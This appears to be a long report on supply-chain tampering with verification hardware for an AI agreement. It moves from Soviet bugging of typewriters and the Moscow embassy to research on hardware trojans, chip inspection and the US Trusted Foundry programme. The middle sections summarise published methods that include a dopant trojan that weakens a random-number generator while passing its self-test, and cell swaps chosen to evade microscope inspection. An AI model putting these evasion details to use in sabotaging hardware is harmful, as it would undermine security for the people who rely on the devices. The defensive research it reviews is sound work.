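About 25 people at Fort Meade inspected the returned equipment, first by eye and then by X-ray, and compared the X-rays with known standards for each item. Many expected to find a bug in the encryption machines, but those were clean. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on the power switch of a Selectric. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw circuits that should not have been there inside the metal bar, which looked like a single piece to the naked eye.

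The next morning his colleagues argued about what he had found. Some Selectrics had an electronic memory, which could account for extra circuits, but his colleagues decided that this one was probably bugged because so many of the circuits were inside the bar. The technician said he was lucky to find it and could easily have missed it after looking at so many X-rays.

Engineers then took apart an altered typewriter and an unaltered one side by side, photographing and filming every part. This gave them a list of differences, including an extra screw, a modified switch and the new latches. They trained people from other agencies to inspect and X-ray equipment in the field, and the remaining ten altered typewriters turned up in Moscow and Leningrad. Finding the first implant had taken specialists weeks, but once inspectors knew what differences to look for, much less experienced people could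 help with the search.

For a network tap, the verifier could keep untouched units from every batch at home and X-ray every tap before it leaves. But the typewriters were an easy case for two reasons. The Soviets altered a small number of machines after they left the factory, so plenty of unaltered ones were available for comparison. If an attacker changed the design or the whole batch, the reference units would have the same fault. The implant was also large enough to show up on X-ray film. An extra circuit board in a tap might show up too, but a change to a few transistors inside a chip would not.

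### A building made by the other side

The new office building was part of an exchange that would give each superpower a new embassy in the other's capital. Under a 1972 agreement, summarised in the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*, the host country would supply the materials for the foundation and structure and build them itself. The Americans would use their own workers only to finish the inside of the top four floors. According to Hyde, the State Department accepted Soviet labour and materials because American workers in Moscow would have meant Soviet workers in Washington, Soviet workers might be cheaper, and the Soviets had built every other foreign embassy in Moscow.

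Work began in 1979. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in its *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987), compared how the two countries ran their building sites:

| | Soviet site in Washington | American site in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Poured on site | Cast in advance by the Soviets elsewhere, with no American supervision |
| Supervision | About 30 Soviet staff for 100 American workers | 20 to 30 US Navy construction personnel for 600 to 800 Soviet workers |
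| Materials | Soviet staff inspected everything before use and often stopped work over doubts | Less exacting inspection, with priority given to the schedule |
| Plans | Rooms marked only as office space | Almost every office identified by name |

The Americans also installed cameras and perimeter sensors, but a series of "mishaps" soon disabled them. The Soviets could therefore work on the structure in their own factories and on site, and they knew from the plans which rooms mattered most.

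American officials knew the Soviets would try to bug the building, but they accepted the arrangement partly because US intelligence agencies believed they could find and neutralise any devices afterwards. In 1980 Victor Sheymov, a defector from the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them this would be impossible. He warned that the KGB planned to put devices in the concrete and steel beams, and to add others later through furniture and equipment. The Americans had independent confirmation by 1982 but didn't stop work until August 1985, when the building was about 65% complete.

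Inspectors then had to search a finished structure. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012), Soviet workers had altered steel reinforcing bars to act as transmitters. They had also mixed wrenches, pipes and unconnected electronic parts into the concrete to confuse scanners and metal detectors. Intelligence sources told the Los Angeles Times that hundreds of small bugs were there only to distract the inspectors from the larger devices in the pillars, walls and floors (*Tiny U.S. Embassy 'Bugs' Called Decoys for Big Ones*). Hyde's second statement, *Embassy Moscow* (1990), reported that engineers had begun to worry that removing more devices would weaken the building. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary who led an investigation, concluded in 1987 that the Americans still didn't understand the technology or the strategy behind it.

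These inspectors had no untouched building to compare with theirs, because Soviet contractors had made every beam for this one project. X-rays could reveal an odd piece of metal in the concrete, but without a clean example, the inspectors couldn't easily tell whether it belonged there or was a bug, a decoy or rubbish.

In December 1991 the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, gave the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, the plans for bugging the building and some of the devices. Strauss told him that if he tried to use the building, people would assume the KGB had held back a quarter of the bugs. Bakatin may well have been sincere, but the Americans had no way to check that he had disclosed everything. If a prover admitted altering some of the taps in its data centre, the verifier would have the same difficulty confirming that the others were unaltered.

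### Rebuilding the top floors

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended in 1987 that the government demolish the building, although it had already spent about $23 million of the $65 million budgeted for it. The administration agreed in 1989 and asked for $270 million to clear the site down to the basement and foundation and build again. GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990), a fact sheet from Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, found that security accounted for most of the cost. It also described three alternatives, at estimated costs of between $222 million and $336 million:

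- Take the building down to the fourth floor and rebuild from there.
- Put up a new office building on another site and turn the existing one into flats.
- Put up a secure annex on another site and finish the existing building for work that didn't need protection.

The State Department objected that these options were too expensive, too slow or not secure enough, and Congress didn't want to pay $270 million. In March 1991 the department proposed what it called a "top hat", which would replace the top floor with three secure ones built by Americans with American materials (Los Angeles Times, *Three New Stories for U.S. Embassy in Moscow Urged*, 1991). That October, congressional negotiators instead provided $100 million to start a separate building beside the bugged one (Los Angeles Times, *New Embassy in Moscow OKd*).

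After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia agreed in 1992 that Americans could do the work themselves, and the United States chose the top hat plan. Contractors with top-secret clearances demolished the eight-storey building down to the sixth-floor slab, then added four new floors and a penthouse. Armed American guards escorted the materials into Russia from Finland. The fifth floor became a transition to the restricted area above, and the lower floors housed public functions and less sensitive work. Staff could move in from May 2000. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a total cost of more than $370 million.

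The builders made new rooms whose materials and construction Americans controlled throughout, and moved the secrets there without having removed every bug from the lower floors. This is close to Cankaya's rule about relying only on domestic chips.

Hyde had argued against leaving part of the building bugged. He doubted that people could confine every sensitive remark to a few special rooms, and pointed out that ordinary office gossip would help the KGB identify staff it could recruit. But he admitted that nobody could guarantee that even a completely new building would be free of bugs. American construction would make bugs fewer and easier to find, making an attack riskier and more expensive.

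That is the reasoning behind deterring a covert adversary, but deterrence requires a serious penalty for getting caught. The United States retaliated for the bugged building mainly by keeping the Soviets from fully occupying their own new embassy in Washington. States expect to spy on each other, and the KGB evidently thought the risk worth taking. An AI agreement would have to penalize tampering much more heavily.

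### Repairs, guards and old records

The typewriter scandal led the State Department to protect office equipment throughout its life, not only in transit. It used emergency funds to set up more secure ways of buying, storing, shipping, installing and repairing typewriters and other machines. Its budget request for 1988 included another $15 million for this work, and that year it built a facility to inspect and pack machines going abroad. Repairs needed particular attention in Moscow, where the embassy employed more than 200 Soviet citizens in support jobs until the mid-1980s. This gave the KGB many opportunities to approach people with regular access to the building.

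American staff could also be a weak point. In December 1986 Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the embassy, revealed that he had helped the KGB obtain classified material. The embassy's alarms all depended on a single guard post, so the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence considered a worst case in which Soviet agents had spent hours in the most sensitive rooms and all the communications equipment was suspect. The NSA had protected that equipment during shipment with marked staples and light sensors less than three years earlier. The State Department began preparing a request for money to replace and analyse equipment that might have been compromised.

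Even good protective packaging can fail if people misuse it. In 1984 an NSA chemist visited a US Navy ship to see how its crew stored secret keys. The man in charge had taken all the keys out of their tamper-proof canister at once, and he told her that the plastic bags it came in were excellent for storing fish bait. Maneki notes that the NSA had been supplying such products without training anyone to use them, and that it later set up a branch to provide that training.

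Discovering the typewriters late made it hard to work out what the Soviets had learned. The Federal Bureau of Investigation tried to find out when each machine had arrived, which room it had been in and who had used it, but failed, partly because the State Department routinely destroyed such records every two years. A verifier that found an altered tap would need the same kind of information to decide which of its past findings it could still trust. It should therefore keep custody records for at least as long as it relies on the tap's evidence.

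For the building, the delay mostly wasted money and time. If the Americans had stopped work when Sheymov warned them in 1980, they would have lost only part of a foundation, but by 1985 most of an eight-storey building was standing. Espionage caused only part of the overspending. GAO's *Overseas Construction* (1987) reports that the State Department had expected the whole embassy complex to cost between $75 million and $100 million, while Congress had appropriated $192 million. The auditors blamed poor Soviet materials and slow progress as well as security. GAO's later review, *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1987), found that security improvements were the most expensive changes.

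### Keeping secrets and producing evidence

An embassy mainly needs to stop information from getting out. The altered typewriters still typed every letter correctly while giving the Soviets a copy. A prover fears the same kind of leak from a rival's tap, but the verifier also needs the tap to record the traffic accurately. The Moscow cases provide evidence only about eavesdropping, though tampering before delivery can have other aims, as it did with the pagers that exploded in Lebanon in 2024.

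A listening implant has to transmit what it collects, so a better radio receiver might have detected the bugs in the typewriters. A search for suspicious signals would miss a tap altered to leave out forbidden traffic, because the tap has nothing extra to send. An equivalent of the top hat wouldn't help either, because the tap has to stay on the link it monitors, whereas diplomats could move their conversations upstairs.

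A verifier can use a second network tap to expose packets missing from the first tap's record. The embassy had no equivalent check, because a bugged typewriter left no errors in the letters it typed. Discovering the tampering years later would still be worse for a verifier than it was for the embassy. The Americans could assume the worst about what the Soviets had read, and change their codes and plans. A verifier would have to decide whether its rival had kept the agreement all that time, without a traffic record that could settle the question.

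## Circuits altered during manufacture: what experiments could hide and find

The implants in the Moscow typewriters showed up on X-ray film, but someone with access to a chip's manufacture can do serious damage by changing two or three tiny parts among hundreds of thousands. Inspectors found 37 of 40 such changes in the best-documented test. A later study of the images from that test showed that a better-informed attacker could have chosen changes the inspectors would have missed.

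### From layout file to packaged chip

Chip designers usually describe in code what a circuit should do, and software assembles it from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each do one simple job, such as inverting a signal. The software arranges the cells in rows, plugs the gaps with filler cells that do nothing, and routes the wires. The designers then send the foundry a layout file, which gives every shape on every layer.

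The foundry turns the layout into masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer onto a silicon wafer. It builds the transistors first, partly by doping the silicon with traces of other elements to control how it conducts. It then adds layers of metal wiring on top, joined by vertical connections called vias. Machines then cut the wafer into separate dies for packaging.

A change can enter at any of these steps. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who intercepts the layout file, breaks into the foundry's file storage or works at the foundry. One person with access to the files could swap one standard cell for another, and the rest of the factory would make the altered chip as usual. Adding circuitry is harder because it needs spare room and new wiring. Changing the doping requires changing the masks for that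 step. At packaging, a worker could substitute another die for the genuine one.

### Doping changes that passed the tests

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes a trojan that adds nothing to a chip and alters only the doping of existing transistors. This can leave a cell's output stuck at 1 or 0 while the wiring stays the same. The team worked with layouts and simulations and didn't manufacture anything. At the time, nobody had publicly reported a hardware trojan in a real product.

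Their main target was a random-number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use these generators to create secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The circuit produces each 128-bit number by encrypting one changing value with another. The trojan fixes one of these values completely and, in the version the team tested, all but 32 bits of the other. An attacker who knows the fixed parts has about 4.3 billion possibilities to try, instead of 2^128. The output still looks random to everyone else, because good encryption turns even very similar inputs into unrelated outputs.

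The altered generator passed NIST's statistical tests for random numbers. It would also pass Intel's built-in self-test, which runs each time the chip powers up and compares a 32-bit checksum of the output with the correct one. The attacker only needs to find fixed values that produce the right checksum, which takes about two billion tries in simulation. Intel had left out the usual test ports so that nobody could use them to attack the generator, which left the self-test as the only check on whether the circuit worked.

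The team also altered two gates in part of an encryption circuit designed to prevent anyone from learning the key by measuring the circuit's power use. The altered gates draw extra power when they process certain data but still give the right answers, so no test of the outputs could expose them. In simulation, someone who knew about the change could work out the key from the power measurements. The common power-measurement attacks that the team tried worked no better on the altered circuit than on the original.

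Either trojan could give a prover the signing key it needs to pass off a lookalike as the genuine network tap. If a weakened generator produced the key, the prover could find it by trying every key the generator could produce. A power leak might be even easier to exploit, since the prover supplies the tap's electricity.

### Doping under an electron microscope

Becker and colleagues described their trojans as "practically invisible to optical reverse-engineering", meaning the layer-by-layer comparison of a chip with its layout. They conceded that a dedicated setup might eventually reveal the doping, but thought this would be impractical for a chip with millions of transistors.

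A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that a scanning electron microscope can reveal it. The microscope fires electrons at the chip, which charges the surface, and measures the electrons that come back. A contact connected to a large conducting region can draw replacement electrons and looks bright, while a more isolated contact stays charged and looks dark. The doping determines which contacts are isolated. The team examined a real 180-nanometre chip containing circuits that use the same trick to hinder copying, and could tell all four combinations of doping apart. They could hardly see any difference through an optical microscope.

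Inspectors can detect the changes, but they have to photograph an additional layer, and distinguishing all four combinations takes up to 16 times as many images. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that a small encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates needs 77 images at the lower magnification, so it could need more than 1,200 at the higher one.

They also knew which cells to examine, so their experiment doesn't show how often inspectors would find one altered transistor in a whole chip. The basic technique is still in use. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging*, a 2026 conference paper, calls it an effective way to analyse failed chips. The trade magazine EDFA (2025) describes using it on 10-nanometre chips to see doped wells, though these are much larger than the spots Becker and colleagues altered. Dorschel and colleagues expect imaging the doping across an entire die to be costly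 and difficult.

### Forty planted changes in four chips

Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested a cheaper inspection that examines the cells but not the doping. They used four real chips, made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. Each figure refers to the smallest structure the factory can reliably produce, so the 28-nanometre chip was the most modern and densely packed.

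Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate. Nobody could alter them after manufacture, so he altered the layout files, which created the same kind of mismatch. He made ten changes at random positions in each file. Four made the chip look as if someone had added a working cell where the design had only filler, and six made it look as if someone had replaced one working cell with another. The inspectors didn't know what the changes were or where they were.

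They used a milling machine and a chemical etch to remove the silicon from the back of each chip, then photographed the lowest layer, where the cells are, with a scanning electron microscope. The picture of the 65-nanometre chip consists of 4,225 images. Software aligned the pictures with the layout and cropped an image of each cell. It then checked for vias where the layout showed only filler, and compared each working cell with a reference example of the same type.

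| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Software time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

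The inspectors missed only three changes, all of them replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The software raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for people to check by eye. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row on the 28-nanometre chip. The researchers thought a clean room, better software and a microscope designed for photographing chips would improve the results.

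One or two days of microscope time is reasonable for a simple chip in a network tap, but the scanned chips were tiny. At the speed of the 28-nanometre scan, one microscope would take more than three years to scan an 800-square-millimetre AI chip, and the chip's smaller transistors would need sharper images.

### Cells that look alike

Moos chose the replacements without trying to make them hard to see. An attacker who knew how the inspection worked would choose more carefully. Dorschel and colleagues worked out what such an attacker could do, using the files the earlier team had released as *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*.

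Dorschel and colleagues reduced each type of cell to the positions of its vias, combining up to 50 examples to remove errors in individual pictures. They then compared all pairs of cells that had the same width but did different jobs. This method detected trojans better than the original software in most respects. It found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the inspectors had missed, and cut false alarms about replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip from 343 to 91. On the 65-nanometre chip, however, it counted bright blemishes as vias and raised more than 5,000 false alarms, compared with six from the original software. They suggest using the two methods together.

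But they also found that some cells with different functions had identical via patterns. The 28-nanometre library, the foundry's set of standard cells, had five such pairs, and the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each. The 65-nanometre library had none, but its closest pairs were nearly identical. Most of the lookalikes had opposite functions, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it. When the researchers tested swaps between the identical pairs on the 28-nanometre chip, even the new method missed most of the swaps.

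This casts doubt on the perfect scores of 2023. On the 90-nanometre chip, the original software had found all six replaced cells. Dorschel and colleagues showed that the software's basic image matching would miss almost every swap within the ten most similar pairs of cells in that chip's library, so the score depended heavily on which cells Moos swapped.

The team produced layouts for a small processor called Ibex and disabled its security by swapping just three cells for lookalikes in the 65-nanometre version and two in the 28-nanometre version. The swaps needed no new wiring. The altered processor let every program run with full privileges, so any program could read secret keys or bypass the checks on the device's firmware. The team again went no further than layouts and simulation. This trojan was also crude, because anyone who ran a program that attempted a forbidden operation would notice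 that it succeeded. A version that stayed inactive until it received a signal would need considerably more swaps.

A better microscope would reduce noise but wouldn't distinguish cells whose vias are in the same places. Designers can avoid this problem by not using those cells. Excluding all nine cell types in the five identical pairs made the 28-nanometre Ibex only 0.013% larger and increased its power use by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert an excluded cell, but it would no longer resemble any cell in the design. Designers may also need to exclude some cells that are merely similar, because the new method missed about half the swaps in two of the closest 65-nanometre pairs. The parties to an AI agreement could require these exclusions in every chip they plan to inspect.

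### A malicious layout or a swapped die

The inspectors looked for differences from the original layout. Puschner and colleagues assume that this layout is free of backdoors, as do Dorschel and colleagues, so their methods can't find a trojan inserted at the design stage.

This gap is serious for a prover inspecting a tap that the verifier designed. The prover can ask for the layout and confirm that the chip matches it, but it must then work out what half a million cells do. The verifier has a different problem if it uses a foreign foundry. If an attacker altered the only copy of the layout, the foundry and the inspectors would work from the same bad file. The verifier's designers should therefore keep a protected copy of their own. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers authenticate the files they send to the foundry, restrict access to them and log every change.

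The pictures also leave out much of the chip. They show the lowest layer from behind, so they would miss changes to the wiring above it, as well as the doping changes that Becker and colleagues designed. Electrical measurements can cover a whole chip, but they usually require a "golden chip" that is known to be clean. Inspectors can't be sure they have one unless they can rule out doping changes. According to Becker and colleagues, such measurements also miss trojans more than about 10,000 times smaller than the circuit around them. Two altered cells on the 28-nanometre chip would be about 700,000 times smaller.

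Because inspectors destroy the chips they examine, a packaging worker could also put altered dies into a few cases and hope the inspectors' random sample misses them.

### Scanning a chip without destroying it

A scan that left the chip intact would let inspectors examine the same chip that goes into the tap. *Nothing can hide from ptychographic X ray laminography* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) proposes using X-rays instead of grinding chips away. In ptychography, researchers move a sample through an X-ray beam in tiny overlapping steps, record how the rays scatter at each step, and use a computer to reconstruct an image.

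The sharpest X-ray images so far have a resolution of 4 nanometres, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. That would be fine enough to see individual transistors, but the sample was less than 5 micrometres across, and the researchers had to cut it from a commercial chip with an ion beam. They had earlier imaged a chip made with a 16-nanometre process at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres, using a related method that works on flat samples without cutting out a piece.

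Speed is the main obstacle to inspecting chips with X-rays. Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution* describes an earlier X-ray system that could image a square 5 micrometres across in under a minute. The system would have needed almost four weeks to cover the part of the 28-nanometre chip that the electron microscope scanned in 36 hours. In 2025 the Swiss group still described X-ray imaging as too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) proposes to speed it up by exploiting the regular structure of chips. This would also reduce the X-ray dose, which can damage the sample.

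The Swiss scans also need a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that few inspectors have nearby. A team at NIST has built a smaller instrument inside a modified electron microscope. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over 10 hours, which had previously taken the instrument 240 hours. They think two hours would have produced comparable images. Even at that rate, scanning the area examined on the 28-nanometre chip would take about seven months.

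The resolution was 75 to 80 nanometres, too coarse to check the cells on a chip that modern. Improving it is difficult because the number of X-ray photons required rises with the fourth power of the sharpness, as *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* explains. Images eight times sharper need about 4,000 times as many photons. The NIST team also had to grind the sample down to a few micrometres of circuitry on a thin layer of silicon, so the chip could not have gone back into a device.

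Software could save some time by choosing where to scan. *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment at Argonne National Laboratory in which an AI agent used live X-ray images to find the boundary between two regions of a chip. This would help an inspector who already suspected a particular part of a chip, but an inspector looking for two altered cells that could be anywhere would still have to scan the whole chip.

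Infrared inspection is much cheaper and leaves the chip in place. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, and *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes shining a lamp through the back of a mounted chip and photographing the lowest metal layer with a lightly modified digital camera. The method works on packages that leave the back of the silicon exposed, and it shows only large and medium-sized features. It could reveal that a die had been swapped for one with a different floor plan, which destructive inspection of another chip can't do, but it would miss a few altered cells. A verifier could usefully photograph every tap's chip this way before shipping and again after installation, and send a few chips for destructive inspection under an electron microscope.

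### The detection rate of one inspection

Inspectors in the 2023 experiment detected 92.5% of the changes overall, but that rate can't be assumed to hold for every chip and every attacker. At 40 nanometres and above, they found all 30 changes. That is compatible with a true detection rate of about 90%, which would produce a perfect score about 4% of the time. At 28 nanometres they found seven out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The improved software would have found all ten, but the results were already public when Dorschel and colleagues did their work, so a new blind test would be more convincing.

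These are rates for finding a single altered cell. Inspectors need to find only one altered cell to expose a trojan, so a trojan that alters several should be easier to catch. An attacker could remove much of this advantage by swapping the same pair of lookalike cells each time, because software that missed one swap would probably miss the others too.

Planners can reasonably assume that a single inspection will find about 90% of added or replaced cells on a chip made at 40 nanometres or above, provided that the layout is trustworthy and the designers have left out the lookalikes. About half is a safer assumption for replaced cells at 28 nanometres until somebody repeats the experiment blind. If the lookalikes are still in the design, a well-informed attacker could push the rate close to zero at either size. Nobody has measured a comparable rate for doping changes, and the rate is zero for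 a trojan already in the layout.

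## Making chips at home: the US Trusted Foundry programme

Dorschel and colleagues note that microscope inspection usually destroys the chip, so inspectors can check only a sample. A state can instead control who makes its chips. The United States has used the Trusted Foundry programme to try this since 2004 for its weapons and intelligence systems. The programme secured a supply of older chips, but it couldn't keep up with the most advanced ones, and it gave assurance to only one government.

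### What a domestic foundry keeps out

In an ordinary commercial factory, somebody could copy a chip's design files at any step of fabrication, according to *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a white paper from NDIA, a US defence industry association. A thief could use the files to build the chip or look for weaknesses in the system around it, or could alter them and slip them back into production. Making the chip in the US with vetted staff denies a foreign foundry these opportunities.

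Other people still have access to chips made in the US. Matthew Hicks, a hardware security researcher at Virginia Tech, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* that it is unrealistic to assume spies couldn't recruit workers at an American foundry. He also thinks it is much easier to hide a trojan in design code or a licensed block of circuitry than to add one at the foundry. The NIST white paper on collusion supports him, since it ranks the designer as a more important conspirator than the manufacturer.

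If an American verifier has the main chip for its network tap made in New York, its engineers may still use design software and licensed blocks written abroad. Jason Oberg, co-founder of the chip security company Cycuity, says suppliers disclose little about the security of such blocks. The machines that print the circuit may also be foreign. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) reports that the Dutch company ASML became the United States' only source of these machines in 2001. Making a printing machine recognise and alter one customer's chip would be an extraordinarily ambitious attack. Design software is a more realistic threat because it handles the circuit in a form that is easy to change. After fabrication, a packaging worker could swap the die, and someone who controlled the test equipment could let a bad chip pass.

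### Dependence on IBM

National Semiconductor had run the NSA's own chip factory since 1990. But new factories were becoming more expensive, and production was moving to Asia. In 2003 Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications. The Defense Department and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry programme the next year. They gave the work to IBM, the only US-based company that could meet their needs for advanced chips.

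In 2006 the programme began accepting firms that offered older technology, and it later added design, assembly, packaging and testing. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, accredits the suppliers, which must obtain security clearances for their premises and staff. Accreditation therefore depends mainly on who makes the chip and how they work, rather than on examining the chip itself. According to NDIA, the clearance required for the top category rules out most foreign factories, and the programme's other requirements put off some American ones. In return, suppliers got only the right to compete for orders. Since 2012, Pentagon policy has required its most important systems to use accredited suppliers for any chips custom-made for military use.

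Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed the programme in 2015 and presented their findings to Congress in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015). By August 2014 the programme had 64 accredited suppliers, 16 of which could fabricate chips. Only IBM offered the leading-edge processes the department needed. The GAO generally counted 90 nanometres or smaller as leading-edge. Industry officials said contractors made little use of suppliers other than IBM.

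In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, whose main investor was an arm of the United Arab Emirates government. The transfer was complete by July 2015, and Mak told Congress that the department had no near-term alternative. An advisory board had warned ten years earlier that the department dealt with supply problems only as they arose. The department's strategy guarded against malicious changes and stolen designs, but not against losing its only supplier.

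The Department of Defense kept its access to IBM's former chipmaking operation by getting GlobalFoundries to run it through a US subsidiary. But by 2017 the most advanced process in the programme was 32 nanometres, while commercial factories had reached 14. No other accredited supplier could go below 90 nanometres. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes below 12 nanometres, and the department bought too few chips to persuade the company to continue. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis in DoD's Trusted Foundry Program*, Intel and the Taiwanese company TSMC had already been making chips for some military customers for years without belonging to the programme.

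A verifier that wanted a few thousand taps would have even less influence over a foundry than the Pentagon did. The foundry might retire the process while data centres still needed spare parts. The verifier could order a lifetime's supply at the start, but it would then have to guard the stock for years.

### From trusted factories to measured assurance

In May 2020 the Pentagon's director of research and engineering for modernization told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022), he wanted a "zero trust" approach instead, in which the department would assume that nothing it buys is safe and validate everything before use. This would let it buy advanced chips from commercial factories.

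The department called its method quantifiable assurance. The office buying a chip would first estimate how an attacker could alter it and how well different countermeasures would work. It would then choose countermeasures and justify the remaining risk. Finally, a group of government laboratories would check whether the analysis and the plan were complete and correct.

Officials justified the change partly on commercial grounds, arguing that an advanced factory needs specialists from all over the world and so couldn't follow the trusted foundry rules and stay in business. They also pointed out that engineers can now load the sensitive functions into a chip after manufacture, so the foundry never sees them. The department tried this approach in a programme for military GPS receivers. Cankaya and colleagues make a similar argument for using FPGAs in network taps.

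Some of the techniques available for commercial factories would suit a treaty better than others. NDIA had reviewed four groups of them in 2017:

- Divide the circuit between several chips, so that only one needs a trusted foundry.
- Disguise the circuit, for example with gates that look alike but do different things.
- Build the transistors at one foundry and the wiring at another.
- Compare the finished chip with its layout.

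Disguising the circuit would be a mistake in a device that both sides need to study, and designers should leave out lookalike gates if they want microscope inspections to work. Splitting manufacture between foundries helps mainly because the first foundry doesn't know how the transistors will connect, and that advantage disappears if the parties publish the design. Dividing the circuit is more promising, because each side could then concentrate its checks on one small chip.

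Industry was sceptical of zero trust for hardware. NDIA's *Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021) called the idea unproven, with unknown costs and effectiveness, and warned that poor implementation could create a false sense of security. Two of its principal authors worked for GlobalFoundries, which had a commercial interest in the existing programme. But another, John Hallman, now at the design software company Siemens EDA, told Semiconductor Engineering that checking hardware as thoroughly as zero trust requires was still too much work. He recommended concentrating on the most critical components.

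The department had trouble putting the method into practice. Congress had ordered it to set security standards by January 2021, and it missed the deadline. That April the NSA declined to help lead the effort because it couldn't expand its capacity in time. A year later the department's deputy under secretary for research and engineering wrote that nobody could plan a transition until the method had been proven to give enough protection. He also complained that the DoD Inspector General had misrepresented how well trusted foundries worked. The Inspector General replied that the report didn't assess how well either approach worked.

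The deputy under secretary's objection is hard to answer. Estimating risk numerically requires detection rates, and the microscope experiments show how much these depend on the attacker. The effect of clearances and guarded factories is no easier to measure, since nobody has published a figure for how many attacks they prevent. Combining them with testing makes sense if an attacker who gets past the guards still risks being caught by a test.

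### The position in 2026

The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) tells the department's branches to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available. Otherwise, the branches can use "evidence-based assurance" or another risk-based method that the head of the branch approves. The evidence can include test results, security features and the use of an accredited supplier. The instruction doesn't mention zero trust or quantifiable assurance.

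Blessing reports that the department has often waived its rules to save money or time, and that the heads of its branches can still do so. He also found no published standard for how much evidence is enough. A treaty would need to be much stricter, because a rival would have no reason to accept a waiver the other side had granted itself.

Chesebrough (2023) counted 83 accredited suppliers. The largest contract announced that year, worth up to $3.1 billion over ten years, went to GlobalFoundries for chips at 12 nanometres and larger. GlobalFoundries' *From Fab to the Field* lists accredited plants in Malta, New York, and in Burlington, Vermont. For more advanced chips, the department awarded Intel $3 billion in 2024 for a programme called Secure Enclave. Blessing sees the old danger returning, because Intel might abandon the manufacturing process for these chips for commercial reasons.

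The NSA is writing detailed guidance for chips that don't come entirely from accredited suppliers. Its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* sets three levels of assurance, based on how badly the failure or subversion of the whole system would hurt the country and how critical the chip is to that system. In August 2026 the NSA published a set of practices for custom chips at the first level, along with a catalogue of threats to custom chips that has 18 categories, according to ExecutiveGov. It has not yet published practices for custom chips at the other two levels, but it has published practices for FPGAs at all three.

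Rambus, a company that sells chip security technology, notes that the new guidance still requires accredited processes unless the buyer requests a waiver. The guidance recommends extra validation for any stage outside those processes, from the first design requirements to delivery. It mainly covers single chips, rather than packages that combine several, and excludes the firmware and software that run on them. It also leaves most questions of confidentiality to other rules. Such guidance would help a verifier check whether its tap worked correctly, but it would do much less for a prover worried about leaks.

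### Trusted by one side only

If an American verifier makes its tap in an accredited plant, the staff's security clearances reassure the Americans. But a Chinese prover knows that the US government vetted everyone who touched the chip, and a plant that excludes foreign nationals also excludes the prover's observers. Closer control of production by one government therefore gives the other less reason to believe that the chip is harmless.

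US export controls add to the problem by requiring a licence before a company can show a foreigner technical data on chips designed for weapons. Governments would need to keep verification chips outside these rules, or license disclosure to the other side's inspectors, before both sides could study the design.

Baker and colleagues point out that a party that doesn't trust a chip's maker must check the design for backdoors and check that the chip matches the design. Domestic fabrication mainly helps the country that owns the factory with the second check. The maker could also keep a copy of the chip's secret key or use its usual authority to sign a malicious firmware update. It could also lie about the chip's speed, which would make any calculation of how much work the chip had done wrong. Inspectors could save time by scanning only the most important part of a chip, such as the module that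 holds its keys.

### Two devices from two countries

Each side could make its own simple device and compare its output with the other's, as Cankaya proposes for the evaluation room. Neither side would then have to trust the other's factory, provided the devices don't share a flaw.

Two factories on different continents could still build their chips around the same licensed circuit block, so the parties should agree on what the device must do and let each side design its own circuit from scratch. Separate design software would also help, though it may be harder to find.

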